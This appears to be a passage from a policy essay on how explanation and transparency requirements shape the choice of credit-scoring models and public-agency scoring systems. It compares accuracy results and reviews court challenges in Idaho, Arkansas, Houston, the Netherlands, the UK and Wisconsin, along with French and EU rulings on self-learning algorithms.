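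*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* raises a different complaint, that consumers often can't use the technical explanations they get. It calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which firms comply on paper and the consumer learns nothing useful. It argues that an account of how the system reached its output is not enough, and that a right to explanation should also include a justification, meaning reasons that stand up under legal, procedural and social norms. The paper is about European law, and the American notice rule requires much less.

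A lender asked to justify a decision could write a persuasive justification that had nothing to do with the model. Congress wanted lenders to give reasons partly to deter discrimination, and an unfaithful reason would let a lender name a harmless factor when a protected characteristic had decided the case. The proposal partly guards against this because it would keep the technical explanation alongside the justification. It would also put more pressure on the choice of model than the notice rule does. A lender would have to know how a factor counted before justifying it, and with boosted trees on 652 inputs, that may differ for every applicant.

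### What remains of the pressure for simple models

Tools that compute reasons after the fact meet part of the notice rule. A lender that runs the Shapley calculation exactly, on the model that made the decision, will name only factors that the model scored. Whether the notice includes every principal reason depends on how the lender grouped the inputs, divided joint effects among them and chose the reference applicant, and neither the regulation nor its commentary settles all of these choices. A lender that uses one of the weaker tools on a complex model might send notices with reasons little better than random.

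The tools have given lenders more freedom in choosing models, but it is less clear that they satisfy the rule. Blattner and Spiess report that many lenders hesitated to adopt machine learning, or adopted it in forms that limited its value, because they were unsure they could meet transparency requirements. A lender that can buy a ranked list of reasons has much less need for an additive model. The evidence for this effect on model choice is indirect, however. The Wells Fargo paper describes a method, but neither it nor the patent application proves that the bank replaced a scorecard.

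Some people who build explanation tools still want to restrict the model itself. Nair and colleagues present a method that works with any model, but they want every credit model to obey monotonic constraints where experts expect risk to rise or fall with an input. They also want predicted risk to change smoothly. The predictions of boosted trees change in steps, so two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a step and get different decisions, which the bank could not sensibly explain to the one it refused. The same objection applies to the traditional scorecard, which assigns points in bands.

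Nair and colleagues ask for a model whose output moves in a sensible direction as each input changes, without sudden jumps. This is a much weaker requirement than a score that a clerk can add up, and meeting it may sacrifice little accuracy. In their simulation, the constrained neural network had an AUC of 0.797 on new data, compared with 0.787 for the unconstrained one, so a bank with similar data would have had reason to add the constraints even if it never had to explain a refusal.

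## What simpler credit models cost in accuracy, and how far the rules explain their use

In the Wells Fargo and Equifax tests, monotonic constraints made neural networks both easier to inspect and better at prediction. The dispute in lending is mainly about how much accuracy, capability or money a builder gives up by taking a bigger step, from unrestricted boosted trees to a regression or scorecard that a person can read.

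How much accuracy lenders lose by using simpler models also affects how far the rules explain their use, because a lender that loses nothing by keeping its scorecard doesn't need a law to make it do so.

### Regression against boosted trees

In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026) compared models that predicted which existing borrowers at the Danish bank Nykredit would default within a year. One of the researchers works at the bank. On 25,285 borrowers left out of training, a logistic regression with three inputs had an AUC of 0.890, and boosted trees with 50 inputs had 0.894. In 1,000 random pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the trees would correctly rank the defaulter as riskier in about four more pairs than the regression would. The gap was slightly smaller for 177,338 borrowers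 from 2021 to 2024.

Brunholm and colleagues then gave the regression better data by keeping each account's state at the end of every banking day. Danish banks usually reduce an account to month-end figures and averages. The new regression learns a curve of weights over the preceding months instead of one weight per input, and a person can plot that curve. It rates someone whose available funds have been falling as riskier than someone whose funds have risen to the same amount.

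This version had an AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.892 using month-end data alone, so most of the improvement came from the daily records. The boosted trees didn't use those records, so the result doesn't show that a readable model would beat trees given the same data.

Schwartz and colleagues found similarly small differences on Lending Club loans. With all the inputs, the AUC was 0.665 for logistic regression, 0.669 for boosted trees and 0.674 for an explainable boosting machine. They did not tune these models extensively, and better-tuned trees might have scored highest.

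*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) found that a plain regression did much worse than boosted trees on Taiwanese credit card data. The gap was about 5.6 AUC points, where a point is 0.01. The paper also cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods by Lessmann and colleagues, in which models that combine many smaller ones gained three to five points.

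Two studies of US credit bureau files suggest why the gap varies so much. In Blattner and Spiess's FinRegLab study, the boosted trees had far more inputs than the logistic regression and led by about five points. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, gave both types of model the same 518 inputs, and the trees led by only about half a point.

| Borrowers | Readable model or regression | Its AUC | AUC of boosted trees |
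|---|---|---|---|
| Nykredit (Brunholm and colleagues) | Logistic regression, 3 inputs | 0.890 | 0.894 |
| Nykredit (Brunholm and colleagues) | Regression on daily data | 0.900 | 0.894 |
| Lending Club (Schwartz and colleagues) | Logistic regression | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| Lending Club (Schwartz and colleagues) | Explainable boosting machine | 0.674 | 0.669 |
| Taiwanese cards (Kanziga and colleagues) | Logistic regression | 0.719 | 0.775 |
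| US cards (FinRegLab study) | Logistic regression, 44 inputs | 0.820 | 0.871 |
| US cards (Blattner and colleagues) | Logistic regression, 518 inputs | 0.863 | 0.867 |

The two American studies used different borrowers and different definitions of default, so their results are not strictly comparable. Still, most of the five points in the FinRegLab study probably came from the extra inputs rather than from the trees' ability to combine them. Nobody can read through 518 weights the way a clerk reads a scorecard, and a lender can lose accuracy just by cutting the list of inputs to a length that people can follow.

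### Whether inspectable models can match black boxes

Cynthia Rudin argues that inspectable models are usually as accurate as black boxes on tabular data (rows and columns where each input already has a clear meaning). The Danish and Lending Club results fit this view, as does her group's success in the FICO challenge.

The Taiwanese result is harder to fit into this pattern. Kanziga and colleagues closed the gap by adding a boosted-tree correction to a logistic scorecard, which brought the AUC to 0.776, but people can't read the correction. By their measure, the scorecard supplied at least nine-tenths of the prediction for only 6.3 per cent of borrowers. The measure exaggerates reliance on the correction for low-risk borrowers, since even a small correction is large relative to a small predicted risk.

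Rudin could reply that plain logistic regression is a weak baseline, and that an explainable boosting machine or better scorecards might have matched the trees. That is reasonable, but it makes her claim hard to refute, because she can always attribute a readable model's failure to insufficient effort. FICO's scorecards also took far more staff time than its machine-learning model, so a lender that gets full accuracy from a readable model may still be paying for oversight through wages.

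### What a better ranking is worth

AUC counts every pair of borrowers equally, but a lender cares most about the people near its cutoff, so approval figures are more informative. Blattner and colleagues compared boosted trees with a linear regression on five variables, approving anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85 per cent. In a good economy, the trees approved 53 per cent of those who would later default, while the regression approved 63 per cent. The trees also approved slightly more of those who would repay, 89.7 per cent against 88.2.

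About 15 per cent of the cardholders in their data defaulted. At that rate, a lender that used the trees on 1,000 applicants would approve about 15 fewer defaulters and 12 more people who repay. If each default cost $2,000, an invented figure, the lender would avoid $30,000 in losses. With a million applicants it would avoid $30 million, which would pay for a lot of validation work, but with 5,000 it would avoid only $150,000, and extra staff and software could use up most of that.

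A lender with an ordinary scorecard would gain less from switching to the trees, because the five-variable regression is a poor model. Its mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) was 0.110, compared with 0.103 for a commercial credit score alone, 0.096 for a logistic regression on all 518 inputs, and 0.093 for the trees. Compared with the trees, the full regression lost about an eighth as much accuracy as the five-variable one.

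Capital rules can make small gains in accuracy more valuable for large banks, many of which use their own default estimates to calculate how much capital they must hold against possible losses. Schwartz and colleagues cite work by Alonso and Carbo suggesting that machine learning could reduce this requirement by 12.4 to 17 per cent. A bank required to hold a billion euros would free at least 124 million, but only if its supervisor accepted the model.

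### When a regulator should require simplicity

A regulator may accept less accurate credit scores in return for control over how lenders use them, so the lender's losses alone don't determine what the regulator should do. Blattner and colleagues analyse this trade-off mathematically. In their model, a lender builds a credit score, but the regulator wants a somewhat different one, perhaps with smaller differences between racial groups or more caution about recessions. The regulator can't take in a credit model with hundreds of inputs, so it sees only a simple description, a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables.

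The regulator can require a model simple enough to see in full and dictate every weight, or it can allow any model and dictate only the coefficients in the description of it. In the second case, the lender matches those coefficients and sets everything else to suit itself.

Write L(x) for the score the lender would like to give an applicant with characteristics x, and R(x) for the score the regulator would like. Under a simplicity requirement, the regulator loses whatever part of R a few variables can't reproduce. If it relies on a description, it loses whatever part of the disagreement L − R the description misses. Simplicity is better for the regulator when

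min average of [L(x) − R(x) − d(x)]² > min average of [R(x) − s(x)]²

where d can be any linear function of the variables in the description, and s any linear function of the variables in the simple model. The regulator should therefore require a simple model only if its disagreement with the lender is harder to describe than its own ideal score. When the two mostly agree, the left side is small and a simplicity requirement wastes accuracy. A large disagreement spread across many inputs can justify the requirement.

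The choice of variables for the description also matters. In one of the paper's examples, a home-equity credit line is a good sign in normal times but a bad sign in a recession, which worries the regulator. A description based on past defaults might capture more of the variation in scores, but it would leave the lender free to reward credit lines. A description based on credit lines would prevent that. Blattner and colleagues call the description that best summarises the whole model "agnostic" and the one chosen to show where the lender and regulator disagree "targeted". They note that many existing explanation tools are agnostic.

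A simple model can even create a conflict between a lender and a regulator who agree on every applicant's risk. Suppose the regulator cares more about one group of applicants. A flexible model can satisfy both by being accurate for everyone, but a simple model has to give up accuracy for some applicants to gain it for others. The lender and the regulator will then disagree about which applicants should lose accuracy.

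### The test on credit card borrowers

Blattner and colleagues tested these ideas on about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained the models on more than 200,000 of these people, with 518 inputs, and tested them on the rest. In their main test, the regulator wanted equal average scores for minority and other borrowers, whom the researchers identified from names and addresses. The descriptions and the simple models each used five variables.

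| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Boosted trees, agnostic description | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Boosted trees, targeted description | 0.0 | 0.103 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.114 |

The approval gap is how much more likely the lender was to approve non-minority applicants. According to the paper's introduction, a simple model reduces the gap by only 1.0 point, but in the paper's results the gap fell from 4.5 points to 1.8 with the lender's simple model and to 1.0 with the regulator's. The trees constrained by a targeted description still did better than the simple models on both equality and accuracy.

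Oversight reduced accuracy even with a complex model. Closing the gap raised the trees' error to about that of the commercial credit score used alone, so the constraint removed more than half of the trees' advantage over the five-variable model. The trees also looked better because that simple model was weak, though Blattner and colleagues report the same pattern with ten and 20 variables. They don't report how a regression on all 518 inputs would have performed under the same constraints, which would have been a more demanding comparison.

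In a second test, the regulator cared only about performance in a recession, while the lender gave it 20 per cent of the weight. To simulate a recession, the researchers assumed that 50,000 people who had recently been refused a card would all default in a recession and all repay in good times. In the recession, the constrained trees had an error of about 0.156, compared with 0.175 for the regulator's simple model. The type of description hardly mattered, because the variables that predicted default were similar to those that revealed the disagreement between the regulator and the lender.

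In the recession test, a lender would prefer a simple model it chose itself to complex trees under the regulator's constraint. Averaged with the lender's own weights, the error is 0.123 for that simple model, 0.131 for trees with a targeted description and 0.142 for the regulator's simple model. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that the lender, too, would prefer the constrained trees to any simple model.

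The results are more useful for supervision than for refusal letters. A description of average behaviour across thousands of applicants can reveal a pattern that worries a regulator, but it can't explain why the lender refused a particular applicant. A US regulator would also find it harder to act on an approval gap since the CFPB removed the effects test. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) extends the analysis to timing by separating rules and checks that apply before training, before deployment and after deployment. A simplicity requirement constrains a lender before it trains a model, when nobody yet knows how much the requirement will reduce accuracy.

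### How many lenders use complex models

European banks' use of AI for credit scoring suggests that explanation rules were not keeping lenders on simple models, since few heavily regulated lenders should otherwise have moved to complex ones. Schwartz and colleagues cite a figure from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, that 54 per cent of European banks were using AI for credit scoring by November 2024. The EBA (2025) itself lists credit scoring among banks' uses of AI and says the technology improves accuracy.

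Yet Brunholm and colleagues call logistic regression the industry standard for predicting default. Both statements can be true, because a bank may use AI for one product, or to check another model, while regression still produces most of its scores. The number of banks that use AI doesn't show how many applicants a black-box model scores, or whether the model has constraints that make it easier to explain.

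British figures are even less specific to lending. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers. According to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, 75 per cent of firms used AI, up from 58 per cent in 2022. Firms saw the greatest benefits in data analysis, cybersecurity, and fighting fraud and money laundering. In an April 2026 letter, the Bank still treated credit risk assessment as one of the "edge cases" into which AI was spreading.

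*An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises a global survey in which poor data, old computer systems and a shortage of skilled staff hindered AI adoption, and lack of explainability was among the top-ranked risks. This is weak evidence that explanation rules stopped any firm from adopting AI, because a firm can rank something as a serious risk and adopt AI anyway, and because the survey covered all of finance, not just credit.

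American evidence ties the use of simpler models more directly to the rules. Both the CFPB in 2020 and Blattner and Spiess linked slow adoption of complex models to lenders' uncertainty about the rules. They describe lenders' reasons but don't estimate how many lenders would have switched under different rules. The Danish results suggest that some would not have. Nykredit would gain four-tenths of an AUC point by moving from a three-input regression to 50-input trees, and it could gain more by keeping regression and using daily data.

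### Comparing countries and types of lender

Capital rules, which have little to do with refusal letters, push European banks towards simpler models. In a paper on the rules under which banks use their own default estimates to set capital, Brunholm and colleagues attribute the use of logistic regression to "strict regulatory constraints". According to Schwartz and colleagues, the EBA has advised banks building models for these estimates to avoid overly complex choices where simpler approaches yield similar results.

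That advice recommends simple models only where they lose little accuracy, and in those cases a bank might have chosen one anyway for its own convenience. Even if banks were found to follow the advice, it would be hard to tell whether it had changed their behaviour. The EBA's surveys could help if they recorded the type of model. Its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026) covered 85 banks in spring 2026 and had a section on AI. The EBA runs the survey twice a year, so it could track the same banks before and after a new rule.

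African digital lenders work under looser requirements. Kanziga and colleagues report that these lenders increasingly use machine learning on mobile phone data, app behaviour and past small loans. Regulators in Kenya, Rwanda, Nigeria, South Africa and Ghana require lenders to document the basis of automated decisions, but the researchers read the region's data protection laws as setting no interpretability standard for credit.

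The contrast with American and European banks is consistent with strict explanation rules favouring simple models, but these lenders also serve many people without credit files or payslips. In Tanzania, Rwanda and Uganda, less than half of adults had an account at a financial institution in 2021. A traditional scorecard has few factors to use for such borrowers, so lenders might have turned to machine learning whatever the rules. The newer lenders also had no decades-old scoring systems to replace.

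Comparisons within the United States have a similar weakness. FinRegLab found machine-learning models concentrated in two groups, large banks and non-bank technology firms, which had different reasons to adopt them. The banks had money and staff, while the technology firms had new systems and lighter supervision. Both had to send refusal letters, so the notice duty did not prevent them from adopting complex models, but the comparison can't show how much faster adoption would have been without it.

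None of these surveys or comparisons isolates the effect of an explanation mandate on the choice of model. A better test is possible for bank supervision, because in 2017 the FDIC generally exempted banks with less than $1 billion in assets from the model risk guidance. Banks just above and just below that threshold should have had similar customers, staff and data, so a difference in their models that appeared after 2017 would probably reflect the guidance. The test might show little difference, because many banks of that size buy their scores from vendors. It also couldn't measure the effect of the notice duty, which applied to both groups.

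## Court challenges to public agencies' scoring systems and what replaced them

Courts can order an agency to stop using a particular scoring system, whereas no American credit regulator gave a lender such an order. Court rulings should therefore show more directly whether requiring an explanation changes the model. But several of the challenged systems were already simple formulas or rules. Claimants couldn't check them because an agency or vendor kept them secret or nobody had documented them properly, and a simpler type of model would not have solved either problem.

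### Idaho's budget formula

The software in K.W. v. Armstrong set K.C.'s care budget by adding and subtracting dollar amounts. The state first called the formula a trade secret. It then offered the budget information to the 12 residents suing at the time if they promised to keep it confidential, according to the Associated Press (2016), but they refused. A partial settlement later made the formula public, but not the assessment that supplied its inputs.

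For that assessment, an assessor worked through a 20-page booklet of tasks, such as copying a circle or asking for food, and rated how well the person managed each one. The assessor then copied the scores by hand onto worksheets and added them up. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho noted in 2016 that a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at their answers but not copy them or use the booklet at an appeal hearing. The booklet's publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, feared losing sales and argued that confidentiality stopped people from preparing for the test.

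Judge Winmill held that withholding the score sheet also violated due process, since nobody can prove a scoring error without it. He suggested a protective order covering only the necessary pages.

The state had also failed to recalibrate the formula every year, though it knew this was necessary, and had never checked whether the tool was cutting budgets arbitrarily. It had abolished an earlier procedure in which staff reconsidered the software's figure. Under that procedure, 62 per cent of the budgets reconsidered went up. The tool's overall error rate was probably lower, if people whose budgets were too low were the most likely to seek reconsideration. A programme manager testified that lawyers had advised the state to halt testing during the lawsuit, so the case delayed repairs.

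Winmill ordered Idaho to work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly, but he did not tell the state what type of model to use. In a settlement he approved in January 2017, the state agreed to replace the tool, with a target of 24 months.

Idaho chose the Supports Intensity Scale, an assessment owned by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. A working group that included the claimants' lawyers had compared three tools, but apparently nobody asked whether participants could see the manual. When the lawyers asked in 2021, the association refused, although the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho noted in 2023 that the association sold the manual on its website. According to the ACLU of Idaho, 20 states and the District of Columbia used the scale.

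The court ruled against secrecy in August 2023 and again in March 2024. It wrote that using the scale while hiding its manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process" (quoted in ACLU of Idaho, *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, 2025). The association then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to restart its search.

On March 31, 2025, Judge Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found the state in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline. He accepted that the state had acted reasonably in selecting the scale, but found it in contempt because it later postponed the launch without asking the court, after federal officials wanted the old and new assessments to run side by side. The claimants also asked the court to base budgets on the cost of each person's approved care plan until a new tool was ready, unless the person chose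 a calculated budget. This would have moved decisions from a formula to case-by-case planning. Winmill refused because he thought the change would delay the permanent replacement.

The old tool was still in use at the time of that ruling, with protections for the people it assessed. The state keeps each person's budget at the highest level they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. In January 2026, the state described itself as back at "square one" in the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). The overview lists money once set aside for services linked to the abandoned model as a possible cut. The department announced a final recommendation for a new tool in February 2026 and published details of a pilot, called LON, in October. Fifteen years after the cuts, the claimants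 have won disclosure and budget protection, but the replacement tool is still unfinished.

### Arkansas home care

Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person received. The state then adopted a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, which grouped people by their diagnoses and their answers to an assessment. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the formula limited most people to fewer than 40 hours a week, while the earlier programmes had allowed up to 48 or 56.

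The Arkansas formula was a set of rules that a person could in principle follow, but senior officials testified that they did not understand it and knew of nobody at the agency who could explain it, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*. Legal Aid, which represented the claimants, also reported that the state's software and the founder of the grouping system had produced different results for the same client. An outside vendor ran the software. If a programming error caused the difference, publishing the intended rules would not have revealed it unless someone also compared them with what the software did.

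Ethel Jacobs, a recipient, challenged the system in federal court. In November 2016, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) that the agency had given her inadequate notice, but rejected her claim that it had no ascertainable standards. The agency therefore had to explain its decision to her better, but the court did not require it to change the formula.

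Seven other recipients sued in state court in January 2017. They said the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, and the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them. They mainly argued that the agency had not told the public enough about the formula when it adopted the rule. Judge Wendell Griffen agreed on May 14, 2018, and barred the agency from using the formula for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services.

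The agency could comply with that ruling without changing the formula. It tried to do so within days through an emergency rule, but Griffen suspended the rule and held the agency in contempt. In April 2019 the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding, five to two, because it considered the emergency rule a proper way to comply, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

Legal Aid had proposed going back to nurses' judgment. A federal Medicaid official, George Failla, told the state that his agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Kevin De Liban, a Legal Aid lawyer, replied that federal regulations did not require an algorithm and that nurses had used discretion alongside an electronic assessment before 2016. But the federal government paid about 70 per cent of the programme's costs, so the state had a strong reason to accept Failla's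 position. By June 2018, 870 applications were waiting and 1,360 people were due for an annual assessment.

The agency dropped the formula on January 1, 2019, before the Supreme Court ruled on contempt. The replacement estimated how many minutes of help a person needed with tasks such as bathing and dressing. The agency also capped yearly costs at $30,000, $20,000 or $5,000, depending on need. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette described the changes as part of an effort to slow Medicaid spending. The lawsuits gave the agency a reason to abandon the formula, but its budget influenced the replacement at least as much as they did.

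Nurses from the contractor Optum assess people with a tool developed in Minnesota, which has up to about 400 questions, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. *Updates to the Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* (Hill, 2025) sets out the short rules that turn the answers into levels of need, which cover mobility, eating and toileting. A person who needs the highest level of physical help in all three is "Intensive", and a person who needs it in two is "Intermediate". Anyone else who qualifies for the programme is "Preventative".

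Suppose a woman scores 3, the required level, for mobility and toileting but 2 for eating, which makes her Intermediate. If these definitions matched the 2019 caps, one more point for eating would have raised her limit from $20,000 to $30,000. She can work that out from the rules without a lawyer, but she can't use them to tell whether the nurse should have given her a 2 or a 3. People kept arguing after the rules became clear, but the argument moved to the assessment. De Liban (2019), in *ARChoices Update*, called the new tool controversial and reported that recipients wanted to form a group to have a say in decisions about the programme.

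In November 2025 the agency proposed returning assessments to nurses for people who receive only basic personal care. A nurse working for the care provider would replace Optum in assessing need, and a doctor would prescribe the care. People in the home-care programme at issue in the lawsuits would stay on the Optum assessment, according to Hill and Inman (2025), in *Updates from Aging & Adult Services*. Hill lists simpler procedures and savings of about $6.2 million a year as benefits and does not mention the litigation.

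### Houston's teacher ratings

The Houston school district used test results to rate teachers and could dismiss those with low ratings. Its Educational Value-Added Assessment System, owned by the software company SAS, estimated how much a teacher's pupils had improved compared with what their earlier scores predicted. The system used a type of regression model that estimated the results for many teachers together. The district told teachers that correcting one person's data would require paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's ratings.

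SAS treated its code as a trade secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores. In Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the teachers could take a procedural due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check for mistakes. He rejected their separate claim that the ratings were too irrational to be lawful. He wrote that if a secret algorithm made fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact.

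The parties settled that October, before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable. It had already let its contract with SAS lapse in 2016. Dismissals then depended more on principals' observations and other evidence. SAS did not have to redesign or disclose anything and could keep selling the same model to other districts.

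Houston is the strongest case here for a simpler model. Even with the code, a teacher would have needed the records of thousands of other teachers' pupils to reproduce a rating. A plain average of the class's own gains would have been easy to check, but it would have adjusted less well for differences between pupils, making some teachers' ratings less accurate.

### Systems for choosing whom to investigate

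The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined records on matters such as work, taxes, housing and benefits to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government withheld the risk model and its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt if it disclosed them. It also did not have to tell people that the system had flagged them.

Civil-society groups challenged the law behind SyRI, and the District Court of The Hague ruled for them on February 5, 2020. It held that the law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because it lacked sufficient safeguards and the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. The government said SyRI did not use a self-learning model, but the court could not check this. Even a short list of rules would have failed the same test if the government had kept it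 secret.

The government did not appeal. It stopped using SyRI and did not replace it with a published or simpler version. The court had not banned data matching in general, and agencies kept combining records under other laws to look for fraud. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved a further law that lets several investigative partnerships pool and analyse data.

The UK Home Office withdrew its visa-streaming tool before a judge could rule on a legal challenge to it. The tool graded applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality, and officials examined red ones more closely. The Home Office refused to publish its list of the nationalities it treated as higher risk. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal campaign group Foxglove argued that using nationality to grade applications was unlawful race discrimination. They also described a feedback loop in which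 closer scrutiny of a nationality led to more refusals, which then made that nationality look riskier.

In August 2020 the Home Office suspended the tool while it redesigned the process, and said it would not use nationality in the meantime. The campaigners had objected to the use of nationality as an input, and removing it left the Home Office free to sort applications by other means. Because the case ended without a judgment, it set no precedent on how much a government must disclose about such a tool.

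### The secret score that survived

Eric Loomis lost a legal challenge in Wisconsin over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge who sentenced him in 2013 had seen his COMPAS results, but its maker, Northpointe, would not reveal how the tool weighted its factors. Loomis argued that he could not test the score's accuracy, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it improperly took account of his sex.

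The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in State v. Loomis (2016). It reasoned that he could check his answers and his criminal record, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Courts could keep using the COMPAS risk-scoring tool, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports containing the scores also had to carry warnings, including that the method was secret and that some studies had found the tool might disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, and Wisconsin kept the tool.

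Northpointe published the general form of COMPAS's violence scale, a weighted sum of a few items such as age and history of violence, but not the weights. The scale was essentially a scorecard with undisclosed points, so it was opaque despite being simple. Cynthia Rudin's group later found that a short rule using age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. The ruling gave Wisconsin no legal reason to adopt such a rule.

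The contrast with Idaho probably has a lot to do with how each agency used its number. The Idaho software set the budget, subject only to a weak appeal, while a Wisconsin judge was supposed to treat the score as one factor among several. That distinction is less reassuring if judges rely heavily on a score they can't examine, and a written warning doesn't enable them to correct the score.

### How the outcomes compare

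| System | Type of model | What people could not check | Legal ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho budgets | Additive formula | Formula, then assessment materials | Due process | Disclosure; replacement unfinished |
| Arkansas home care | Rules that sort people into groups | How the groups determined hours | Notice; rulemaking procedure | Replacement by another tool |
| Houston teachers | Regression run on many teachers together | Code and other teachers' data | Due process | Return to human judgment for dismissals |
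| SyRI | Undisclosed | Risk model and indicators | Right to private life | Withdrawal; other data matching continued |
| UK visas | Traffic-light grading | Nationality list | Race discrimination | Suspension for redesign, before any ruling |
| Wisconsin sentencing | Weighted sums, at least for violence | Weights | Due process | No change of tool; warnings added |

None of these outcomes is a clear move from a black-box model to an inspectable one. Arkansas comes closest, because its new rules are short enough for a recipient to apply, but the old system was also a set of rules. Idaho disclosed a formula that was already inspectable. Houston's teachers are no longer rated by a score they can't verify, but a principal's judgment is not an inspectable model. A principal can give reasons, but nobody can run the same judgment on another teacher to check its consistency.

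Claimants most needed the means to prove a mistake. In Idaho they needed the formula, the data behind it and the score sheets, and in Arkansas they needed someone who could explain how the software assigned hours. An agency could secure these things when it buys a tool by requiring the vendor to let affected people see the manual and let outsiders test the software. Leaving this until later is risky, as Idaho found when it lost more than five years of work on a replacement over a publicly sold manual.

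Disclosure is more useful when the model is inspectable. Once Idaho released its formula, the claimants' expert could examine how the state had built it, and the lawyers could show the judge that most of the original records had dropped out of the data. If the state had used a large neural network, they might have received only weights they couldn't interpret. Secrecy was the main obstacle in these cases partly because the systems were simple enough for disclosure to help.

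These cases are also a poor sample of public scoring systems. People sue when they notice a large loss, such as a 43 per cent cut in care, and can find a lawyer willing to spend years on the case. By 2016 the Idaho claimants' lawyers had earned more than $400,000 in fees, and the main dispute was still unresolved. An agency that chose a simple model to avoid a lawsuit would not appear in the court record, so the cases may understate how much the threat of lawsuits influenced what agencies built.

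## European rulings on self-learning models and on what must be explained

The American judges who ruled against public scoring systems objected to secrecy or unreliability but left the choice of model to the agency. Two European courts, France's Conseil constitutionnel and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), went further and restricted self-learning systems, which revise their own rules while in use.

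### The French limit on self-learning algorithms

In 2018 France adapted its law to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and let public bodies make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Opponents challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws against the constitution. They argued that if a self-learning algorithm could rewrite its own rules, officials could not know which rules had produced a decision.

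The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the law in June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC, because of the conditions attached to it. An agency must tell people that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. If that description would reveal certain legally protected secrets, the agency can't rely on the algorithm alone. On appeal, officials must reconsider the case without relying solely on the algorithm. Decisions based solely on an algorithm also can't use sensitive data such as health or religion.

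The last condition is that an agency must control an algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail and intelligibly how it handled a person's case. The Conseil concluded that no agency may base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

This ban covers public bodies but not banks, and an agency can still use a self-learning system to advise an official who makes the decision. The agency can also use a model trained on past cases, as long as the model stays fixed until staff approve a new version. Boosted-tree models can easily work that way. The duty to explain in detail could be a bigger obstacle for them than the ban, but the Conseil did not say whether a ranking of factors computed afterwards would satisfy that duty.

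There is little sign that the ruling changed French models. Rödl & Partner's *France* describes criticism of two systems. Critics say the national family-benefits fund's fraud-detection algorithm may discriminate against vulnerable people, and they find the criteria of Affelnet, a school-placement system, opaque. A fraud score used only to pick files for an investigator probably falls outside the ban anyway, since the investigator makes the decision.

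A clearer case of redesign in France came before the ruling. In 2017 the data protection authority ordered the education ministry to stop allocating university places by software alone. A law of March 2018 introduced Parcoursup, in which universities' own committees rank applicants. The order was not the only cause, since there had also been a public outcry over the old system's drawing of lots for oversubscribed courses. The committees are harder to inspect than the software was, because the law protects the secrecy of their deliberations. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), the Conseil upheld that protection with one reservation, that universities must publish their criteria afterwards and say how far they used algorithms.

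### Passenger screening

Airlines send booking data to national units that look for passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An EU directive lets a unit compare the data with databases of wanted people or with "pre-determined criteria". Verfassungsblog (2023) quotes the European Commission describing these criteria as search profiles based on investigations and intelligence. Staff then review each match.

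In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the CJEU held that the word "pre-determined" rules out machine-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". The court also cited opacity, because if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, staff can't properly review the match and the passenger can't effectively challenge it in court as discriminatory.

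Like the French ban, this one does not expressly cover a model that stays fixed between approved updates, but the argument from opacity applies equally to a fixed neural network. The judges also required specific criteria that take account of circumstances in a passenger's favour, and objective standards for staff to use when checking each match. A short list of conditions meets these requirements much more easily than a neural network does. The ruling therefore discourages black-box models in passenger screening generally, though it interprets only this directive.

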